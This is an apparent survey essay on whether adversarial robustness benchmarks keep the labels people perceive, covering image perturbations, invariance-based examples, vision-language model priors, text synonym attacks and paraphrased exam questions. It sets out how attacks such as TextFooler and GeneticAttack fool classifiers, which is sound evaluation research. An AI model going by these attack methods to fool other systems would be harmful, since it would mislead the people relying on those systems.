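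The options "something else" and "unclear" are useful because they separate a picture that has gained a new label from one that has only lost its old label. But the judges had just seen the original and knew which label to expect, so they may have been too willing to accept the perturbed copy. Bartoldson and colleagues avoided this by showing the attacked images first and not naming the label. A better test would use their order and offer the four options.

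Testers also have to decide how to score an image once people have rejected its label. Dunn and colleagues treat it as a failed attack, which counts in the model's favor. Applied to the 727 invalid CIFAR-10 images, the possible rules give these scores:

| Treatment of the invalid images | Calculation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as errors | 7,371 ÷ 10,000 | 73.7% |
| Leave them all out | 7,371 ÷ 9,273 | 79.5% |
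| Count deceptive ones as correct, leave out ambiguous ones | 7,655 ÷ 9,557 | 80.1% |
| Count them all as failed attacks | 8,098 ÷ 10,000 | 81.0% |

The third rule best fits the principle that a model should match what people now perceive. The fourth can overstate robustness, because a search that stops at an invalid image might have found a valid one that also fooled the model if it had continued. The last three rules give similar results for this network, but the differences would grow with the share of invalid images.

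Human judgments can also change how attacks compare with one another. Zhang and colleagues report how often each attack got the wrong answer it wanted and how often people still saw the same item, but not how often both happened for the same picture. The two rates do set limits on that figure:

| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Same item to people | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF (changes colors) | 1.2% | 18.6% | 0–1.2% |
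| ACA | 6.0% | 28.1% | 0–6.0% |
| ProbAttack | 59.2% | 80.4% | 39.6–59.2% |
| DiffAttack | 84.2% | 75.8% | 60.0–75.8% |
| Concept-based, aggressive | 97.8% | 88.1% | 85.9–88.1% |
| Concept-based, cautious | 97.8% | 96.5% | 94.4–96.5% |

DiffAttack loses at least eight points when its pictures must also pass the annotators' check. That check was stricter than a test of class labels needs to be, because annotators had to answer "no" if a difference in color made the item harder to recognize. A picture of a purple corgi might fail the check and still show a dog, so the low figure for NCF doesn't mean that it changed the class of four pictures in five.

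#### Rankings that reverse

Even when people confirm the labels, a robustness score applies only to the kinds of change tested. Dunn and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet50 with one adversarially trained to withstand small pixel changes. Making the trained network give a chosen wrong answer took larger changes to fine details such as texture, with an average size of 141 compared with 7.4 for the ordinary network. But it took smaller changes to coarse features such as shape, with an average size of 33 compared with 89.

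The trained network was therefore far more robust to fine changes and less robust to coarse ones. Dunn and colleagues suggest that it had learned to ignore texture and so depended more on shape. A benchmark with only fine changes would clearly favor the trained network, and one with only coarse changes would reverse the result.

### What current benchmarks count

Bartoldson and colleagues' network was still first for CIFAR-10 in the rankings given in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026). On RobustBench, the public leaderboard for these tests, networks around 33rd place score about 60%. The leaderboard's notes give the size of the changes to the images in enough detail to show that one entry used a limit of 7.9 brightness levels instead of 8.

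Newer benchmarks still use norm bounds. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can break published defenses, sets a limit of 8 levels for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and describes this as standard. Under such a rule, an attack that turns a horse into a convincing dog counts as a success. Bartoldson and colleagues leave open how much invalid images affect scores on ImageNet, whose larger photographs may be harder to disguise within the same limit. The results from Gaziv and colleagues suggest that larger photographs can be disguised too.

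Checking the 2,629 failures would cost about $170 if five people each spent five seconds on every image and earned $9.45 an hour. Judging all 10,000 attacked images would cost about $660, but would also reveal any images on which the network kept the old label and people didn't. Checking only the failures would miss those images.

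## Models that stay constant when the label has changed

A model is excessively invariant if it keeps its old answer after the label people perceive has changed. Standard tests don't reveal this failure, so researchers look for it by changing an input until people perceive a different label, then checking whether the model's answer changes too.

### Two kinds of adversarial example

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines this fault and its opposite in the same terms. It assumes an idealised labelling oracle *O* that gives the true label of any input, or marks the input as garbage if it has none. In practice, a panel of people stands in for the oracle. Both definitions compare an input *x* that the model *f* labels correctly with an altered copy *x*′ at a distance of at most ε from *x*.

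- The copy is a sensitivity-based adversarial example if *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*).
- The copy is an invariance-based adversarial example if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) but *O*(*x*′) ≠ *O*(*x*), and *O*(*x*′) isn't garbage.

The sensitivity-based definition leaves out the altered copy's label, on the assumption that no change within ε affects it. If that is true, invariance-based examples exist only for changes larger than ε. Otherwise, a model that correctly changes its prediction to match a new label counts as fooled.

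Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, introduced invariance-based examples, with no limit on the size of the change. They built an image classifier that can run backward, from its final numbers to a picture. Some of those numbers determine the class, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the class numbers from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backward. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes. A search produced nearly the same effect in ResNet152, an ordinary network.

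They largely blame cross-entropy, the usual training objective. It rewards a network for finding enough evidence to name the class, but not for using the rest.

The examples from Jacobsen and colleagues can also be described as sensitivity-based. Suppose a picture of a goose is altered to look like a dog and the network still classifies it as a goose. The network is too invariant if the starting point is the original goose, and too sensitive if the starting point is a real photograph of the dog. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that the difference depends on this choice. Tramèr and colleagues added a limit on the size of the change, because without one, any 8 that a network classifies as a 3 would count as an altered 3.

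### Why no single bound works

A distance is aligned with the labelling oracle if inputs with the same label are always closer together than inputs with different labels. For any input *x*, this means

dist(*x*, *x*₁) < dist(*x*, *x*₂)

whenever *x*₁ has the same label as *x* and *x*₂ doesn't.

A two-pixel picture shows what goes wrong without alignment. Suppose people call it "day" if the left pixel is brighter than 50 and "night" otherwise, regardless of the right pixel. The norm bound limits the largest change to either pixel.

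| Left pixel | Right pixel | People's label | Largest change from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | Day | 0 (original) |
| 45 | 20 | Night | 15 |
| 60 | 90 | Day | 70 |

A bound of 5 is safe because no change that small turns day into night, but a model can satisfy it and still wrongly answer "night" when the right pixel rises to 90. A bound of 70 rules out that error but also requires the model to answer "day" for the picture in the second row, where people see night. No single bound works for both pixels, because the left one needs a bound below 10, which is too small for the right one.

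For every misaligned distance, there is at least one input where a harmless change is at least as large as a change that alters the label. A bound that covers the harmless change therefore also covers the one that alters the label.

Separate limits for the two pixels would solve the problem here, but in photographs the important pixels differ from picture to picture. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of size 19 (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). Random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

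### Would a better distance help?

Tramèr and colleagues prove a lemma that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. The proof shows that anyone who has one can easily make the other:

1. Given an aligned distance, keep one labeled example of each class. To classify a new picture, find the closest example and give its label. This is always right, because the example with the correct label must be closer than all the others.
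2. Given a perfect classifier, set the distance between two pictures to 0 if it gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned.

Researchers therefore can't expect to find a perfectly aligned distance first and then use it to solve the classification task.

The lemma also applies to perceptual distance measures, which estimate how different two pictures look to people. LPIPS, for example, compares the responses that two pictures produce inside a trained network. Even a measure that matched people's sense of similarity exactly could be misaligned with their labels. A husky looks more like a wolf than like a chihuahua, but people label both the husky and the chihuahua "dog". The visual-change score has a related problem, since people tolerate defocus blur far better than color jitter at the same score.

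The lemma matters less for testing than it might seem, because a robustness test does not need an aligned distance. Such a distance must put every 8 closer to every other 8 than to any 3, however differently people write them. A test needs only a set of changes that do not alter the labels of the pictures it uses. A perceptual distance can suggest these changes, and people can check that the labels still hold.

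### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues looked for invariance-based examples in MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only image collection on which researchers had trained networks to withstand large changes.

Their program is designed to turn a digit into a different one by changing as few pixels as possible. Given an 8, it slightly rotates, shifts, slants or resizes the training pictures of other digits and finds the closest match. If the match is a 3, the program groups the pixels that differ and copies only the groups needed to make a convincing 3. The successful examples changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels. A simpler version can change every pixel, but by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

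Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of raters gave the digit the same new label.

| Alteration | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A few pixels, automated | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automated | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automated | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

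The 55% figure may not follow the 70% agreement rule. The paper also reports that 34 of those 100 digits kept their label and 18 had no consensus, which leaves 48 with a new label. An earlier version, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* by Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), gives 48 in the text and 55% in a table. Perhaps 55 digits had a new most common label, but only 48 of them reached 70% agreement.

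The difference between 37% and 88% at the same bound shows how much the program misses, so a low success rate for an automated search is weak evidence that a bound is safe.

### A guarantee of the wrong answer

Some networks come with a mathematical proof of robustness. For one that another team published in 2019, the proof guarantees that the network will keep giving 87% of the MNIST test digits their original, correct labels as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.4.

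Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all 100 automated examples with that bound. Its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade examples, it matched people 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would. (The paper's introduction gives 60% instead of 63%.)

A network that never reacted to the alterations would get the same scores, 63% on the automated examples and 12% on the handmade ones, because people gave new labels to the other 37% and 88%.

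The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the old label. If someone can turn 88% of digits into other digits within the bound, a classifier whose labels always matched people's would have to change its label for those digits. The standard test would then give this perfect classifier a robust accuracy of at most 12%, while the certified network scores at least 87%, so a high score at this bound shows that a network's labels differ from people's. The 88% comes from only 50 digits and could be off by about nine percentage points, but that hardly affects the comparison.

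### Training with larger bounds

To see whether robustness training causes the fault, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of the same design with bounds from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger bounds resisted ordinary attacks better but agreed with people less often about digits whose label had changed. Even networks trained with bounds below 0.1 did worse on those digits than an undefended network.

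The extra invariance also extended beyond the training bound, although the robustness mostly didn't. A network trained with a bound of 0.2 withstood ordinary attacks of 0.3 on only 6% of digits, but it kept its original prediction more often than an undefended network when changes of that size altered the label.

Their comparison of published networks is weaker evidence. On the examples with a few changed pixels, an undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time, and five robust networks agreed 27–58% of the time. But in the 2019 version, the undefended network agreed only 54% of the time, slightly less than two of the robust ones. The robust networks' scores are the same in both versions, so the researchers probably switched to a different undefended network. The other experiment avoids this problem because it uses one network design with several bounds.

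### Why ordinary tests miss it

The certified network also classifies unaltered digits well, so some feature of the pictures must predict the labels even when large changes are allowed. Tramèr and colleagues call such a feature overly robust. For example, the number of bright pixels in an MNIST picture helps to predict whether it shows an 8, even after changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, but people don't identify an 8 by counting bright pixels.

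They describe the problem with a mathematical model. In a simplified version, each input has two numbers. The first is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The second is +1 or −1. In the real world, its sign matches the label only 50.5% of the time, so it is nearly useless for predicting the label. But suppose that whoever prepared the dataset left out unusual cases, so the signs match in 99% of the dataset.

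A model that uses only the second number scores 99% on this dataset. No change smaller than 1 can flip its answer, so it also scores 99% on a robustness test with a bound of 0.99. Yet changing the first number by just over 0.5 flips the true label, and the model's answer stays the same. The test set can't reveal this fault because it comes from the same tidy dataset as the training set.

MNIST digits are centered, straightened and nearly pure black and white. A network can therefore turn every pixel fully black or white before classifying the picture and lose almost no accuracy. This makes it ignore most pixel changes smaller than 0.5. But Jacobsen and colleagues showed in the 2019 version that two pictures people read as a 1 and a 4 can become identical after this step.

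### Partial remedies

If tidy data causes the problem, more varied data should help. Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted the training digits, which truly preserves their labels, before applying the usual adversarial changes. The resulting networks agreed with people more often about digits whose labels had changed. Training also became harder as the bound on the adversarial changes grew, which is a useful warning that networks are being trained to give answers people would call wrong.

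Networks trained this way with large bounds still did worse than an undefended network. That is understandable, because the training still required the old label everywhere within the bound. Rotating and shifting digits also reproduces only some of the variation in people's handwriting.

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) added digits to the training data that had been altered enough to change their correct label. Ten people labeled 500 of the automatically generated examples, and the researchers trained a network on these and ordinary adversarial examples together. The last column below gives agreement with people on 100 handmade examples.

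| Training | Unaltered digits | Ordinary attacks | Digits with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, plus 500 relabeled examples | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows reproduce the trade-off. The relabeled examples recovered more than half of the lost agreement with people but reduced robustness to ordinary attacks by about ten points.

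Retraining a model on altered pictures with outdated labels can harm its accuracy. In an extreme case, Rauter and colleagues retrained the standard network on 500 altered digits with labels supplied by the algorithm, which they describe as the labels of the starting pictures. Its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%, compared with 95.0% when they used people's labels.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same problem in CIFAR-10 photographs. It uses bounds of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, at which some changes alter people's answers and others don't. The method tries to align the network's predictions with the oracle's during training. The paper reports better robustness than earlier methods at both 16 levels and the usual 8, but a network can score higher at these bounds by keeping an outdated label.

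### The trade-off in larger image models

The reason for the trade-off doesn't depend on the size of the model or the image. If a bound is large enough to allow changes that alter an image's correct label, training a model to give the same answer throughout the bound teaches it some wrong answers. The invalid CIFAR-10 images show that the usual bound of 8 levels is large enough to allow such changes in some cases.

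The experimental evidence for larger pictures is mixed. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) gradually turned a photograph of a goose into one of a Scottish terrier, choosing each step so that the network stayed confident that the picture showed a goose. They did the same for about 1,000 photographs, each with five targets from other classes. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the final pictures were almost indistinguishable from the targets, with an average LPIPS distance of 0.002.

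For adversarially trained networks, the final pictures stayed further from the targets. The distance was 0.057 for ResNet-50 and 0.219 for DeiT-S, a different type of network, whose pictures kept visible traces of the original. By this measure, adversarial training made the fault slightly less severe.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also measured each network's confidence in the original image's class across blends of that image and two of the final pictures. Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's average confidence from 0.56 to 0.83, which suggests more invariance, but lowered DeiT-S's from 0.68 to 0.59. They didn't ask people to label the blends, so we can't tell how much of that confidence was misplaced.

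Recent work on models that combine pictures and text provides only hints. *AdPO* (2025) reports that when a larger model used a robustness-trained version of the image encoder CLIP to describe pictures, the descriptions lost detail or contained small mistakes. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) trained CLIP's text encoder to withstand altered wording. When the meaning of the altered text was not constrained, training with stronger alterations moved the encoder's representations of ten class names closer together, and accuracy on unaltered inputs fell. We would expect both results if robustness training erased useful distinctions, but neither experiment tested pictures whose label had changed.

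*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests large robust encoders with changes of 1 brightness level out of 255. Changes this small are unlikely to alter a label, which makes the test fairer, but it can't show what happens at bounds where labels do change. No one has yet compared the same large model with and without robustness training on pictures that people had relabeled, so the trade-off at this scale is well supported by argument but not by measurement.

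### Familiar answers to unfamiliar pictures

Large vision-language models can also miss a changed label because they default to the familiar answer. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All five correctly identified familiar subjects, such as animals and logos, in ordinary pictures and counted their parts correctly. The researchers then altered the pictures, for example by adding a leg to an animal or a stripe to a logo. On the altered pictures, accuracy averaged 17.05% across all tasks, and 75.70% of answers matched the familiar version. Accuracy on mammals with five legs was 2.50%.

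The models might have been unable to make out the extra leg. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined this possibility in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, using a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The model counted correctly in 138 ordinary pictures, but gave the same answer for the edited versions of 131 of them. The researchers trained separate small networks to read the count from the model's internal activity. In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar answer, these networks could read the correct new count partway through its processing, so the information was present in the model but wasn't used in its answer.

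Worked examples in the prompt can help a model answer from the picture. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that adding 16 pictures with correct answers to the prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B on altered pictures by 27.2 percentage points, with little change on ordinary ones. On counting tasks, however, accuracy rose by 29.4 points on altered pictures but fell by 6.3 on ordinary ones.

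Close-ups of the altered area are less dependable. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found that crops and enlargements helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but had weak or negative effects on several open models. The fault also varies with the question. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) reports that all the models it tested were more than 80% accurate when asked about "this" object, even when the picture contradicted what is usual.

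Optical illusions are another test, because models may remember the answers to famous ones. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, found that GPT-5 answered 91.72% of questions about classic illusions correctly, but only 4.45% after they altered the pictures to reverse the correct answer. When they removed the patterns that cause the illusions, the same kind of alteration still lowered accuracy from 96.55% to 52.24%, so the drop came partly from GPT-5's trouble seeing the differences and not only from memory.

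Newer models detect such differences much better. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) removed the patterns that cause the illusions and made one line, disc or patch differ from the other by 10%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 picked the correct one at least 99% of the time. But for some illusions, both it and Claude Haiku 5.5 still gave the well-known answer after the illusion was gone. For example, the Ouchi pattern seems to move because its stripes or blocks run in different directions, and both models still reported movement at least 94% of the time when that difference was removed. Watanabe relied on earlier research for what people see and didn't test the new drawings on anyone.

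## Checking whether reworded text keeps its meaning and label

Text has no equivalent of an imperceptible change to an image. People can't see a change of one brightness level in a photograph, but they can find a single changed letter by comparing two sentences. Even a small edit to text may not preserve its label, because changing one word can reverse it.

Take a one-line film review and a sentiment model, which labels reviews positive or negative:

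| Edit | Review | Label people give | Model's answer should |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | This film is worth seeing. | Positive | – |
| Typo | This film is worht seeing. | Positive | Stay the same |
| Near-synonym | This film is worth watching. | Positive | Stay the same |
| Negation | This film is not worth seeing. | Negative | Change |

Each edit changes or adds one word, so a limit on the number of altered words, the closest thing text has to a norm bound, would allow all three. Sorting edits by type is also imperfect. A typo that turns "not" into "now" reverses a review. "Simple" and "simplistic" are near-synonyms, but a critic who calls a plot simplistic is complaining.

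### What to ask the raters

Researchers have asked people four different questions about an edited text, and the answers can diverge:

- Does it have the same label? "Not worth seeing" doesn't.
- Does it have the same meaning? A review that praises the music instead of the acting means something else but is still positive.
- Is it grammatical? "This film are worth seeing" isn't, but its label and meaning survive.
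- Does it look altered? One attack turned "Great character interaction" into "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical but odd.

As with recolored photographs, whether a model should keep its answer depends only on whether the correct label stays the same. Rewording that keeps the meaning usually keeps the label too, but *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an exception. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label.

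### Synonym attacks that had to satisfy readers

Early attacks on text models swapped words for supposed synonyms until the model changed its answer. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced one of them, GeneticAttack, and reported that people still classified the altered texts correctly. A later attack, TextFooler, made the language model BERT misclassify 85–93% of reviews in three collections.

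Morris and colleagues took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and had ten crowd workers judge each one. Workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The researchers wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

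Some of TextFooler's substitutions were plainly bad. It turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". It changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which makes a complaint sound like mild praise.

The wording of the question affects such ratings. Earlier studies often asked how similar two texts were, and Morris and colleagues point out that people may call two sentences similar because most of the words match, even if the meanings differ.

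The researchers then made TextFooler stricter. The attack represents each word as a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. It had accepted any substitute that scored at least 0.5. Based on further ratings, they raised this minimum to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between whole passages, and added a grammar checker.

| Reviews | Meaning score, before | Meaning score, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
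|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (films) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (businesses) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (films) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

They conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. But the drop of more than 70 points doesn't mean all the earlier successes were unfair, because a similarity limit rejects good substitutes along with bad ones. In one published example, TextFooler fooled BERT by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". Hardly anyone would relabel the review because of that change, yet the stricter attack failed to fool the model on it.

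The limits also affect how attacks compare. TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than GeneticAttack's because it accepted worse substitutes. When both used the same strict limits on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, GeneticAttack's search method succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6%).

### Asking about the label directly

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 adults to judge reviews of up to 50 words, some altered by nine word-substitution attacks. Each person first read five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time, with no two versions of the same review. For each one, they chose a positive or negative label and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw altered reviews beside their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning had been preserved.

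| Attack | Given the original label | Meaning kept (1–4) | Judged altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| FGA (a faster GeneticAttack) | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 2.11 | 60.3% |
| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |

According to the paper's headline figure, people would put 28% of the altered reviews in a different class. But they also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

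BAE and CLARE did worst, at close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both use a language model to suggest words that fit the context, so they can change "the acting was good" to "the acting was bad", which fits equally well. The results often read smoothly, and CLARE's reviews scored above average for clarity, so checking fluency is a poor substitute for checking the label.

TextFooler's result changes how the earlier study should be read, because people gave TextFooler's altered reviews the original label almost as often as they did unaltered ones, even though they thought much of the meaning was lost. Each attack received only about 210 of these label judgments, so the 85.9% rate could be off by about five points. Still, most of the reviews on which TextFooler fooled a model seem to have kept their label, which makes the model's changed answers real errors. Requiring altered text to keep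 its full meaning makes sense for testing a translation system, but it excludes many real errors when testing a sentiment model.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the number of altered words and whether people kept the original label, but people found reviews with more altered words more suspicious. Limiting the number of altered words therefore makes an attack harder to notice but doesn't make the test fairer.

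Their grammar results may be reversed. They report that people found more errors in reviews they believed a person had written, and fewer in reviews with more altered words, while a grammar checker found more errors in reviews with more altered words. The questionnaire asked whether the text *respected* grammar rules. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, the true results are the opposite of those reported. Neither would then be surprising, and the result for altered words would agree with the grammar checker.

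Other checks have rejected far more attacked texts. The *Adversarial GLUE* benchmark (2021) kept an example only if at least four of five annotators agreed on its original label. For most attacks, this removed about 90% of the examples. A rule this strict also discards texts that are merely ambiguous. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), people judged that only 11% of the examples preserved the meaning, far fewer than the automatic scores suggested.

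### Contrast sets

All these attacks are meant to preserve the correct label. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts instead made small edits that usually changed the correct label, and the model had to change its answer to match. Kaushik and colleagues had earlier used similar rewrites as training data.

The edited versions of an item form its contrast set. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write these edits, because they know what the dataset is supposed to test. They also advise against choosing edits because a model fails on them, since the test would then target that model's particular weaknesses. They built contrast sets for ten datasets, and an edit took one to three minutes for most of them.

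In one IMDb review, for example, they changed a "promising" premise to "perfect" and "copious" gags to "hilarious", and rewrote the verdict to match. BERT labeled 93.8% of the original reviews correctly but only 84.2% of the 488 edited ones. On a sample, people labeled 94.3% of the originals and 93.9% of the edited reviews correctly, so the edits hadn't made the reviews harder for people to judge. These people were researchers on the project, but none judged their own edits.

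BERT labeled both versions correctly in 77.8% of pairs. It mislabeled 6.2% of originals and 15.8% of edited reviews. These rates add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the share of pairs with a mistake, so it hardly ever mislabeled both versions. In about 16% of pairs, it labeled the original correctly and gave the edited review the same label, which was now wrong. This is excessive invariance, and the test detects it without a norm bound.

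A good score on a contrast set doesn't prove that a model always follows the label, because experts can write only a few of the possible edits. Language models can now help write more. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) uses a language model to replace exactly one word in a programming question so that solutions to the original question no longer pass.

### Rewording exam questions

Recent tests of language models paraphrase or damage the questions in standard exams. Readers can judge whether an altered question still asks the same thing, even though the correct answer to a chemistry question, for example, doesn't depend on what they perceive.

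In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, then tested 34 models. Most models were less accurate on the paraphrases. On average, a model's answer changed with the wording for 15–30% of questions.

The researchers left manual checks of the paraphrases for later and relied on the models' behavior instead. For example, average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, which they took as a sign that the meaning had survived. But this doesn't rule out faulty paraphrases, because accuracy would also match if every paraphrase had the same small chance of changing the question. If that chance were 3%, about 14% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase among the five (1 − 0.97⁵).

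*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) provides some reassurance about paraphrasing in general. Models often answered a paraphrase correctly after getting the original question wrong. This would rarely happen if the paraphrase had changed the correct answer, so at least part of the variation in their answers must come from the models.

The most reliable way to preserve the answer is to use edits that can't affect it. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) swaps the names of people in arithmetic problems or writes "$5" as "5 dollars", and discards any pair in which the edit creates an ambiguity. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies fixed rules to the text, partly because paraphrases can introduce ambiguity. However, real users reword questions much more freely than these edits do.

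People need to check freer edits. *TrustDABench* (2026), which tests data analysis, had ten experts vote on each altered task and kept only those that at least 90% of the votes approved. About 14% of the candidates failed. Some of those tasks were supposed to become unanswerable, so the 14% isn't simply the rate at which correct answers changed. In *EST-PRM* (2026), three researchers checked 500 altered chains of mathematical reasoning without knowing how each had been altered. When the edit added extra steps, 99.2% of the chains kept the same final answer, but only 96.4% still had valid reasoning.

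#### Searching for a paraphrase that fails

As with noises and photographs, a search for paraphrases that change a model's answer can favor those that don't keep the original meaning or label. In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), one language model rewrites a problem, another checks that its core meaning is the same, and the process repeats until the tested model gives a different answer or the attempts run out.

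Suppose 1% of the rewrites that pass the check change the correct answer, and the tested model always gives the new one. If the model also gets 5% of the other rewrites wrong, about 17% of its recorded failures are correct answers. For a better model that gets only 1% of the other rewrites wrong, the share rises to about half.

*RoParQ* (2025) gives the paraphrasing model the correct answer and the other options, which should help it preserve the question's meaning. But the paper then selects questions that a model answers reliably in some wordings and not in others. This also favors paraphrases that changed the meaning.

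### Can a language model check the answer?

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked their edits more thoroughly than most. They count an edit as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to find it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions from six exams after the researchers had added typos, split or merged words, or deleted small words such as "of". It found a problem with five (0.2%), typically because an edit had damaged a phrase such as "greater than". Three experts judged a smaller sample, and their verdicts matched GPT-5's 94% of the time.

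Judging from these figures, the experts seem to have objected to questions far more often than GPT-5 did. If GPT-5 approved nearly every question in the shared sample too, then 94% agreement means that the experts objected to about 6% of them, roughly thirty times GPT-5's rate. The experts also agreed with one another only 89.2% of the time, which couldn't happen if all three had approved almost everything. The paper doesn't give the experts' own rate of objections, so the 6% is an inference.

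The difference matters because the models' losses were similar in size. Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model, lost 4.3 percentage points when the questions had typos and 4.6 when small words were missing. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 and 8.3 points on the same exams. If 6% of the questions had become unanswerable, that could explain much of Claude's loss but not all of GPT-5's. By default, every word has an even chance of a typo, so some questions probably became unreadable.

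The researchers also had three experts and GPT-4o rate paraphrases that GPT-4o had written. About 98% of the experts' ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. GPT-4o matched their rounded average 83.3% of the time, but its ranking of the paraphrases had a correlation of only 0.447 with theirs. When nearly every paraphrase is good, a judge can match most of the scores by rating everything highly, but a useful judge also has to find the few bad ones. The correlation suggests that GPT-4o was less reliable at finding them.

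How well judges match people depends heavily on the task:

- In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), a language model and a majority of human annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether answers to exam questions were correct, with a kappa of 0.98 to 1.00.
- In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a model scored how far sets of responses shared a meaning. It gave exactly the same score as two experts 66% of the time and came within one point 91% of the time.
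- *FaithformBench* (2026) contains edits meant to make a step of mathematical reasoning invalid. People agreed with GPT-5.2 about whether the edit had worked on 95.9% of 219 items.

High agreement on correct answers is therefore weak evidence that a model can spot a shift in meaning. A judge's verdicts may also depend on the wording of its instructions, and *JudgeSense* (2026) is a benchmark for measuring how much.

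The direction of a judge's errors matters too. In seven of the nine disagreements in *FaithformBench*, GPT-5.2 rejected an edit that people accepted. A judge that strict discards some good test items. GPT-5 seems to have been too lenient in the tests by Romanou and colleagues, and a lenient judge leaves in questions whose original answers are no longer correct. People could look for these by reading the approved questions on which a model's answer changed. If the answer changes on 5% of 10,000 questions, they would have 500 to read.
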